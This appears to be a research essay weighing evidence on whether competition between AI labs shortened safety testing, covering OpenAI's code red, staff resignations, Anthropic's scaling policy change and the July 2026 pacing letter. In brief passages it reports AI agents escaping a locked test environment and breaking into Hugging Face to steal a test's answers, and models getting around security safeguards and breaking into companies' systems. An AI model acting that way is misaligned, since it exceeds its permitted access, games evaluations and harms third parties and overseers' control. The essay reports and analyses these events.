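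The shift doesn't show that safety work suffered. These outlets name advertising, agents, Sora and longer-term research as the delayed projects, and none reports that OpenAI took staff or computing power from safety testing. A company in a hurry might well do that next, but showing that OpenAI did would require further evidence.

The stronger claim about haste concerns OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2. On 5 December The Verge published *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Its unnamed sources said OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December, but that pressure from competitors had "moved the release forward" to 9 December. OpenAI launched it on 11 December. The sources were off by only two days, so they probably knew something about the plans, but they could still have been wrong about why the date had changed.

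Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives denied GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3. In remarks quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025), Simo said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months and doesn't turn models around in a week. Executives added that selected customers, including Notion and Zoom, had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn points out that this would mean the model was complete before Altman's memo.

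Most of this reply is compatible with The Verge's account. A company can spend months on a model, have it ready in November and still bring the launch forward by a week or two because of a rival. Only Simo's remark about why the launch came that particular week contradicts The Verge, and an email from whoever set the date could show which account is right.

*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, a TechCrunch article, mentions that some employees "reportedly asked" OpenAI to delay the release so that it would have more time to improve the model. TechCrunch was relaying someone else's reporting. If that reporting is right, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 earlier than some of the people working on it wanted, but they may have wanted time for better answers or fewer crashes rather than more safety testing. The article doesn't say whether safety evaluators were among them.

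Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 was better on nearly every dimension of safety. Her examples were self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The customer trials don't supply the missing information about other risks, because a legal start-up or a note-taking company tests whether a model is useful to its business and has little reason to check whether it could help someone make a weapon.

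The threat from Google also turned out to be smaller than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. The memo was therefore a misleading guide to how much trouble OpenAI was in, but it is still just as good as evidence of race pressure, because that depends on what Altman feared when he moved the staff.

### Unnamed staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

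Reports that rely entirely on unnamed people are harder to assess than documents, as the accounts of testing on GPT-4o and o3 showed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, has an unusually large number of sources. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both labs had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

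The sources said some insiders thought the problems with controlling these models were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones entirely. They also described debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. People who took part in such arguments, or heard them, can report them reliably, and two dozen people are unlikely to have invented them. But some of the sources were outside the companies, and Mills doesn't say how many. "Many employees" is also the sources' impression of their colleagues, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may spend most of their time with others who are worried.

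Headlines made the report sound more settled than it was. The Axios headline used the phrase "models too powerful to ever release", which leaves out the insiders who expected a fix. Business Today's headline, *'Stop training new models'*, put one group's demand in quotation marks as if an employee had said it, but the Axios article only paraphrased it.

Some of those who understood the models' risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. This is a prediction, since the article doesn't identify a model that executives released against the advice of their safety staff, and it describes both companies as still holding back the models in question. Several employees also felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which is an opinion about people they may not deal with often. A prediction can be good evidence if the person making it has watched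 the same executives make earlier decisions, but the article describes no such decisions, so a reader can't tell whether the fear comes from experience or from a general distrust of management.

The fear also may not be about a race, since a company with no competitors could still release a dangerous model to make money. The sources don't describe a shortened test or name a rival whose launch worried the executives, so the article adds almost nothing on the first two parts of the test.

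An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements might slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that using a model only in-house doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might go more slowly or withhold models "even when it costs us". The spokesperson gave the example of a delay in pretraining, the first stage of training, to allow more security work. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* objected that the report included no answer from executives to the charge about profits. Anthropic's statement comes fairly close to an answer, but it is a promise about what the company may do.

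In the same IBTimes UK article, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. If they testified, questioners could ask which executive they had in mind and what that person had done. At least one current employee was already speaking openly about the general problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", in a post quoting an essay by his chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic employee could evidently say that much under their own name, so anonymity was probably more useful for criticizing executives.

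Amodei publicly disputed the same reporter's next Axios story, which described a belief among some Anthropic staff that people would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026) covered his objection in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he held this view himself. It adds that he did not address his own earlier remarks about handing some safety-critical decisions to AI. His denial is good evidence of the position he wants to defend in public, but it can't show what some of his employees believe. It also gives no particular reason to doubt the report of 24 November, which was about a different matter.

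Outsiders can compare the employees' prediction with a decision Amodei announced six days after that report. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 over safety and security concerns. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He also said Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained internet access.

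Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, so these decisions are some evidence against the fear that profit will always win. But they also make the companies look good, and Lotz gives no original start date for Anthropic's training run, so readers can't tell how long the delay was. The employees were also mainly worried about releases. Postponing a model that doesn't exist yet is probably easier than withholding a finished one that customers would pay for, especially if a rival is about to launch something similar.

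## Resignation statements that name the race, 2025 and 2026

The unnamed employees in the November 2026 Axios report feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Three former employees have blamed competition between the labs more directly, and under their own names. Steven Adler explained in January 2025 why he had left OpenAI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Shaya Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic around the end of August, published a letter to his former colleagues in November. In their statements, all three described how people at the labs think about their rivals, but none described a safety test that a lab cut short.

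### Adler's "very risky gamble"

Adler left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years of safety work, which included evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. On 27 January 2025 he wrote on X that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside".

He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. Even a lab that wanted to be careful, he argued, had to worry that others would cut corners to catch up, so all of them sped up. He hoped the labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

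This is a plausible account of how a race could damage safety without anyone wanting it to, but writing it required no inside knowledge of OpenAI. Adler cited no model, launch date or meeting, and he didn't say that OpenAI itself had cut corners. He had left two months before DeepSeek released its cheap reasoning model, so the model can't have been his reason for leaving. His remarks about a race seemed like a response to the news because he posted them on the day investors panicked about the model.

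Adler was more specific that April, in the Financial Times report on OpenAI's shortened testing. OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models, and he said the public deserved to know if the company wasn't following through. Outsiders could compare that promise with OpenAI's published safety reports, so his comment is more informative about the state of safety work there than his resignation post, although it doesn't explain why the tests were missing.

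### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* counted him among a series of "safety-focused researchers" to leave the labs, but his job was to help make models more capable. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) says he had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two companies.

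News outlets disagree about when he announced his resignation. AP says he posted on Tuesday, but Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), says Monday. Tuesday is almost certainly right. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune a day after Nolan, gave the date as 8 September, a Tuesday, and The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* places the posts on Tuesday night. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces the first post with the date 9 September, probably because of a time zone difference.

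Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human abilities, and a self-improving system would design and train its own successors.

He also made narrower claims about his colleagues, most of which TheWrap quotes. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers who chose their words to sound sensible in the press had expressed fear in private. He said that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

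Coxon could know some of this first-hand, such as whether senior colleagues told him they were afraid. But four months is a short time to learn what a whole company believes, and his claim that the companies are irresponsible is an opinion.

The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated more of the thread in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, including Coxon's description of joining this race and entering its "endgame" as an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He was hopeful about coordination, and thought that warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace. But he thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Forlini complained that Coxon hadn't told the public what to do about the danger. That is fair, but he did urge other researchers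 to use the moment to "call for different conditions".

The day after his posts, Coxon gave an interview that is more useful than the thread for judging whether Anthropic had cut corners. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he said, giving the example of skipping steps in the oversight process. He also thought that "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

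Coxon's admission that he had no example of a skipped test is credible, because one would have greatly strengthened his accusation that Anthropic was gambling with people's lives. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic never cut corners. He had worked there for only four months, in pretraining, which comes long before the final safety evaluations, so he could easily have missed a rushed test. The admission covers only Anthropic, but his thread doesn't identify a rushed release at OpenAI either, where he had spent most of his three years.

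Some of the press coverage slightly changed Coxon's meaning. AP reported him as saying that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety. He wrote that Anthropic's staff wanted to get there first because they thought that was the safest outcome. Stanciuc (2026) was more careful in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointing out that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under but never called it fake. The motive for winning would matter if a test found something alarming, because a manager who wants to win for the sake of safety at least has a reason to take the result seriously, while one who simply wants to win has a reason to ignore it.

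The posts had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Forlini. The large audience made the claims more influential but added no new testimony. Lichtenberg (2026), also in Fortune, argued that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that the size of the audience and the political moment were new.

### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

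Neither company immediately responded to AP, but two Anthropic employees answered Coxon publicly under their own names. Such replies are less common than resignations and in some ways more informative, because the people making them still work at the company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was "trying its best", but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence arising from AI self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected.

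Samuel Marks leads a team at Anthropic that works on ways to oversee AI systems. Writing in a personal capacity, he agreed that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said developers kept going because of commercial incentives and because they believed they were racing "less responsible" rivals. Many staff, he wrote, "desperately want to slow down". He also linked to the July 2026 letter in which more than a thousand lab employees asked the US government to help pace AI development.

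TheWrap's report that Marks had confirmed the truth of Coxon's posts is too broad. Nolan said more accurately that the two men had confirmed "some of Coxon's assertions". The table compares Coxon's claims with the replies quoted in the press.

| Coxon's claim | Hubinger | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| They think this could happen by the end of the decade | Gave his own estimate for a longer period, the next ten years | Roughly confirmed ("in the next few years") |
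| Senior people sound calmer in the press than in private | Did not address | Said senior staff are more concerned, but not that they hide it |
| Anthropic's staff feel locked in a race with less responsible rivals | Did not address | Confirmed for AI developers in general, and added commercial incentives |
| Many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed the stakes | Did not address | Did not address |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Said Anthropic was trying its best | Did not address |

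Marks supports Coxon on the race, but Hubinger does not. The question is what people at the labs believe, and Marks is a good witness because he works with them every day. But he may have been part of the same conversations as Coxon, and people who worry about extinction probably seek each other out at work, so his reply is weaker corroboration than a survey of staff would be.

Marks also added money to the explanation. In Coxon's version, Anthropic's employees race out of a sense of duty. Commercial incentives would push a company to hurry even if its staff thought every competitor was responsible. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Marks didn't say how much of the hurry came from each motive, and it may be impossible for insiders to tell, since an employee with shares can also sincerely believe in the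 mission.

Hubinger's estimate attracted the most attention, but it isn't evidence that he knew something outsiders didn't. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the survey had no ten-year limit, so he was more pessimistic than the comparison makes him look. Still, many people without access to an unreleased model had reached broadly similar views. The admission that Anthropic lacked a plan is more valuable because it came from the person responsible for much of the work, who was in the best position to know.

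### Zarkesh and the duty to stay ahead

Zarkesh had been at Anthropic much longer than Coxon. He joined in October 2024, researched how to train models to operate a computer, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He left after nearly two years, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. He explained how he came to doubt this in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December.

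Zarkesh once shared the Anthropic founders' belief that the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He thinks the founders were sincere. But he argues that anyone who believes Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good also has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead of them. Staying ahead becomes a duty, and giving up a safety principle can seem reasonable if it helps fulfill that duty.

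Zarkesh argued that the same belief gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its rivals. If the company trusted OpenAI, it would find it harder to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds. Employees feel this pressure personally, because someone who took the job to help the world doesn't want to conclude that the work may have made things worse. He wrote that he hadn't fully recognised his own motivated reasoning until he left.

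Zarkesh explained how the same belief, which Coxon had described in a sentence, could change a company's decisions. He described three stages in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to regard progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so Zarkesh must have learned about the earliest stage from others, but he was there for nearly two years of the later period.

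In October 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduced a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One was that Anthropic had commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord on superintelligence. If the quotation is accurate, it almost exactly matches the view that Zarkesh attributed to his former colleagues.

The view could also be correct. If Anthropic really is more careful than its rivals, falling behind by choice would leave less careful companies in front, and Zarkesh accepted that there is "real value" in being competitive enough to influence the industry. He objects that people inside the company can't judge the matter fairly. But he wrote after three months of talking to hundreds of people, including employees of other labs, who had their own reasons to think Anthropic was too suspicious of its competitors. Those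 conversations may have given him a new bias, even as he recognized an old one.

This makes it important to separate what he saw at Anthropic from what he concluded afterwards. The clearest observation in the letter is that he was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that would risk the company falling behind. He doesn't describe a decision that failed to clear the bar. He also charges more broadly that Anthropic sped up OpenAI and Google by competing with them, and sped up China through distillation, which means training one company's model on the answers of another's. These claims are about other companies' behaviour, and running an infrastructure team gave him no special insight into it.

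OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs normally keep secret. Zarkesh called this an "olive branch" because the figures could help the labs agree on a common pace, though he acknowledged that OpenAI might expect such a measure to favour it. He feared that Anthropic would struggle to support any pacing rule that would make it lose its competitive position, and would find reasonable-sounding objections to each one. Outsiders can check this prediction, which will prove wrong if Anthropic signs a rule that clearly puts it at a disadvantage.

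### Data retention and the pledge to pause

Zarkesh gave two examples of Anthropic's safety policies giving way to competitive pressure. In one, by Zarkesh's account, Anthropic decided to end zero data retention and then reversed the decision. Under zero data retention, an AI company doesn't store a business customer's prompts or the model's answers. Banks and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this, but it makes misuse harder to detect because investigators can't review past conversations.

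The example supports his argument only if Anthropic feared losing those customers to a rival. It might instead have accepted their objections about privacy, or found that its contracts obliged it to continue. The letter links to a trade-press article but doesn't date the reversal or quote anyone on the reason. Zarkesh calls the reversal "recent" and had been gone for three months, so he may not have been at the company when it happened. Anthropic's announcements of the two decisions, and any messages in which managers discussed what competitors were offering, would help establish the reason.

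The other example is much stronger, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The October 2024 version contained an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same level of danger without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

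Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall, according to The Straits Times. Zarkesh and the company agree that competition prompted the change but disagree about whether it was a good reason. Anthropic's explanation is better evidence of motive than the anonymous accounts of why OpenAI moved its launch dates, because Anthropic was explaining its own rule. The company flatters itself by claiming to be the careful one, but it also concedes that its rivals' behaviour now helps determine how careful it will be.

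When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it gave up a commitment to allow more time in a future emergency. An evaluator who needed another month could once have cited a rule that obliged the company to wait, but under the new policy a manager can reply that a competitor is too close. The withdrawal did not in itself take time away from safety work, and neither Zarkesh nor Calvin, who also listed it among his complaints, named a test that it shortened.

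Amodei answered Calvin's criticism at length. According to thezvi, he gave his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model, strictly filtering biological requests and supporting California's SB 53. thezvi agreed that these decisions had hurt Anthropic considerably, but thought that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

Zarkesh also praised Anthropic for embedding outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and called these "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". They are a problem for the simplest version of his argument, because a lab that put staying ahead above everything else wouldn't have made them. But they are compatible with a lab that slows down only when events are very serious, as they were in 2026, when Anthropic's own models had broken into real companies'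 systems and the public was alarmed. The delay also shows that the company can still slow down without a pledge, although nobody outside could have held it to account if it had decided not to.

### From a belief in a race to a shorter test

OpenAI conceded that testing time for GPT-4o had been tight but denied that Google was the reason. Coxon, Marks, Zarkesh and Anthropic's own explanation of its policy all support the claim that fear of less responsible rivals shapes what Anthropic does, but nobody has identified a test, launch or team that lost time or resources because of it. Neither case fills the gap in the other, because a belief held at Anthropic doesn't explain a date set at OpenAI.

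A lab leader's belief that she is in a race does not necessarily lead to shorter tests. If she is convinced that a reckless competitor is three months behind, she might tell the evaluators to finish in one week instead of three. She could instead hire more evaluators, start testing earlier, or move staff from a less urgent product. If she justifies being in the race at all by her lab's greater caution, she has some reason to protect the tests, because the justification fails without them. Coxon's remark that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" implies that shortened tests are inevitable. It seems likely that labs sometimes shorten them, but one would need the testing schedule to know whether a lab had.

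Anthropic had recently acknowledged that safety and speed sometimes conflict, saying in a statement quoted by AP that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nolan noted that executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI had tended to deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, arguing that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. Both positions can be true, because a model that follows intentions better still takes time to test.

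Statements about strategy deserve consideration even when they don't report a shortened test. Coxon's main fear was that a lab would begin training a superintelligent system without understanding how it thinks. Even if the lab took its time and completed every evaluation in its safety framework, he would still consider that decision catastrophic. Zarkesh also questioned strategy, asking whether Anthropic should be pushing the frontier at all. Nobody can answer that question from test logs, but employees who heard the company's reasoning can help answer it, as can outsiders who think the reasoning is bad.

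An insider's statement that the labs are racing doesn't show that he saw somebody skip a safety check, though headlines can lead readers to assume he did. Coxon said within a day that he hadn't seen this happen at Anthropic. Either man's account would have been far easier to check with a dated example, such as a training run that began before the security work was finished, or a proposed delay that managers rejected because of OpenAI. Confidentiality duties may have prevented them from giving one.

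### Sharma and Hitzig

The press has also grouped resignations with warnings about a race when the people resigning were mainly worried about something else. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left their jobs. Scripps News reported the departures together as signs of a tension between moving quickly "in a fiercely competitive market" and keeping strong guardrails.

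Sharma's letter was about values. He wrote that it was hard to make sure that principles governed actions, and that he had seen this in himself and at the company. He mentioned constant pressure to set aside what matters most, which could include pressure from competitors, but he didn't say where it came from. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a whole series of interconnected crises as well as from AI and bioweapons. His position would have given him a good view of whether Anthropic's safeguards work was short of time, but he didn't say that it was.

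Hitzig made a clearer argument in a New York Times essay titled *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* ChatGPT's users had told it about their medical fears and relationship troubles, creating what she called an "archive of human candor". She argued that building an advertising business on this material would give OpenAI an incentive to influence people in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand. She also thought the company might already be eroding its principles to maximise engagement, which could make users more dependent on ChatGPT.

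Hitzig's warning is about how OpenAI makes money. Competition may have made the company keener to find new revenue, and Scripps News made that connection. But a monopoly could sell advertising against people's confessions just as easily, possibly with less fear of losing users. Competition had even delayed the advertising Hitzig objected to, when Altman postponed it and other projects two months earlier because Google's Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI.

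## The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs released a public statement about the pace of AI development. They included Coxon, who signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic, and Hubinger and Marks, the two colleagues who later replied to him. Coxon, Adler and Zarkesh spoke out individually after leaving their labs, but the signatories still worked at the labs when they signed, and some of them were lab leaders.

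*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to create technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make models improve faster than people can understand or control them. The letter argues that society may therefore need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

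A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

The breach probably persuaded some people to sign, though the statement itself doesn't mention Hugging Face. The idea is older than the breach. Metz and Ghaffary point out in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had called in June for a way to "slow or temporarily pause" AI work that might be dangerous.

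### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatories on launch day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), a programmer who saved a copy of the launch-day list, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Five days after the launch, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 in *Open letters about AI development*.

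Anyone can check the named signatories against their public profiles. The anonymous entries give only an employer, so readers have to trust that the organisers confirmed each signatory's identity. The organisers evidently knew who at least one pseudonymous signatory was. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had changed it because they thought "roon" was cooler.

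The signatories include many of the people who decide how fast the labs move. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with several of his co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, also signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

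Anthropic endorsed the petition outright. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace the development of frontier models and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools for doing so. Sam Altman did not sign, but told reporters that "we agree on a lot of the principles", according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

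These endorsements made signing much safer than it was for the Right to Warn letter in 2024, when only one of the five current employees who signed gave a name. In 2026, about three quarters of the launch-day signatories gave their names. An Anthropic researcher who signs the same text as the chief executive risks very little, so the signature is hardly a statement against the researcher's own interest.

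### What a signature does and doesn't tell us

The signatories wanted tools for slowing development later, if it became necessary. They didn't claim that any lab had rushed a release, and they mentioned no model, deadline or skipped test. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause".

In a broadcast interview that thezvi quotes, though, Wildeford took the letter to mean that competition was "pushing them to put out products faster than they know how to control". That reading goes beyond the text, because the signatories wrote about pressure not to slow the acceleration of AI research, and a lab could give in to that pressure and still test every product thoroughly.

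Coxon signed the letter and later accused both of his employers of racing, yet he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. Someone who knew only that he had signed could easily have assumed that he had seen this.

A signature is also weak evidence that the signer agrees with every clause. thezvi admired the wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether the time to act had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, found the text evasive for much the same reason. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while many signatories meant human extinction.

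The personal comments are more informative. Seventy people had left comments by the end of the first day, and a few wrote about safety work inside the labs. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt that all the labs were "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that safety gets "momentary attention before it's right back to the race again".

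Hadfield's comment is the closest to an observation, but he describes pressure to cut corners without giving an instance of anyone doing so. He also wrote that he doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. Wolverton can't have seen inside all the labs, and he presents his view as a feeling.

Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". This is a clear first-hand description of schedule pressure, but he attributes the pressure to the rate of AI progress and doesn't mention a rival. If Anthropic's own models are improving too fast for its safety staff to keep up, they would have to sprint even without a competitor.

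### Why ask for a collective brake?

People who ask for a coordinated slowdown presumably think they can't slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in his comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web, was unimpressed: "It is their company. They could just stop."

Sinofsky's point holds for Amodei, who can postpone a training run, but not for an engineer who can't. Gao's use of "willing" is also important, because a chief executive who says that competition makes it impossible to slow down usually means that his company would lose more by slowing down than he is willing to accept.

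Wanting a collective brake also doesn't prove that race pressure keeps a lab from slowing down alone. A lab that could stop for a year without losing a single customer would still want one, because its rivals would automate AI research in the meantime and the danger the signatories describe would still arrive. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." He could have been describing race pressure, meaning that a lab which slowed alone would be ruined, but he could also have meant that slowing alone would achieve nothing.

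Many signatories seem to have signed as a precaution. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, wrote that "we may never need" deliberate pacing, but that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if attempted without proper care, and preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. Someone could support the letter for these reasons without feeling hurried at work.

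Others were mainly worried about automated research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of his team's work every month and that this has significantly increased its rate of progress. A company with no competitors could have the same worry, but it could slow its own research whenever it liked, without an international effort. So concern about automation may explain why the signatories want a way to slow research, but it doesn't explain why they want an international one. The reason they give for that is competition.

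The employees don't all have the same competitor in mind. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination between American labs was feasible but was much more afraid of an arms race with China. The economist Christian Catalini objected to the whole plan on these grounds, asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Employees worried about China are still describing a race, but competition with China doesn't easily explain why OpenAI would launch a product a day before Google's conference.

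Public relations is a less flattering explanation. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI had admitted a week earlier that its agents had broken into another company, so it had good reason to want to look responsible, and its endorsement didn't oblige it to do anything. The company's influence may have come partly through safety staff who believed in the idea. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that Jasmine Wang coined "pacing" in this sense. Either way, the text isn't testimony independent of the employers. But public relations is a poor explanation for the 267 anonymous signatures, since those signers got no credit.

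Critics also suspect large AI companies of using safety rules to keep out smaller competitors, since a limit that slowed every lab equally would keep the leaders in front. Companies do lobby for rules that suit them. Four days before the pacing statement, technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison says that 235 companies signed it, eventually including OpenAI but not Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed. Self-interest is less likely to explain why people at Thinking Machines and Inherent signed the pacing statement, because a limit might leave those two smaller labs behind. A company's interests are also weak evidence of why an individual researcher signed, since the researcher's reasons may differ from management's.

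These explanations could all be true at once. The statement is good evidence that many insiders, including some who set the pace, accept that competition makes it harder for a lab to slow down. It provides no evidence about whether competition shortened a particular test.

### How many signed at each lab

thezvi reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, who counted the signatures on the evening of 28 July and took the number of employees at each lab from LinkedIn.

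| Lab | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 546 ÷ 5,567 = 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 350 ÷ 10,473 = 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 199 ÷ 10,219 = 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 1,095 ÷ 26,259 = 4.2% |

These percentages are rough, partly because LinkedIn relies on people to keep their own profiles up to date. The 199 signatories in the third row also include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, but Google as a whole has far more than 10,219 employees, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%. OpenAI later had 394 signatories, according to Korbak and colleagues, which would raise its share to 3.8%.

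Which employees are counted matters even more. The list includes recruiters and account executives, but most signatories with listed job titles are technical. If half of Anthropic's employees were technical and all 546 signatories came from that half, about 20% of its technical staff would have signed.

The share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, since the company has always attracted people who take these risks seriously. They may also have found it easier to sign because their chief executive had done so, and some may have felt that he expected it. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations. The nine in ten Anthropic employees who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree with the statement, since some may not have seen it in time and others may have thought it too weak.

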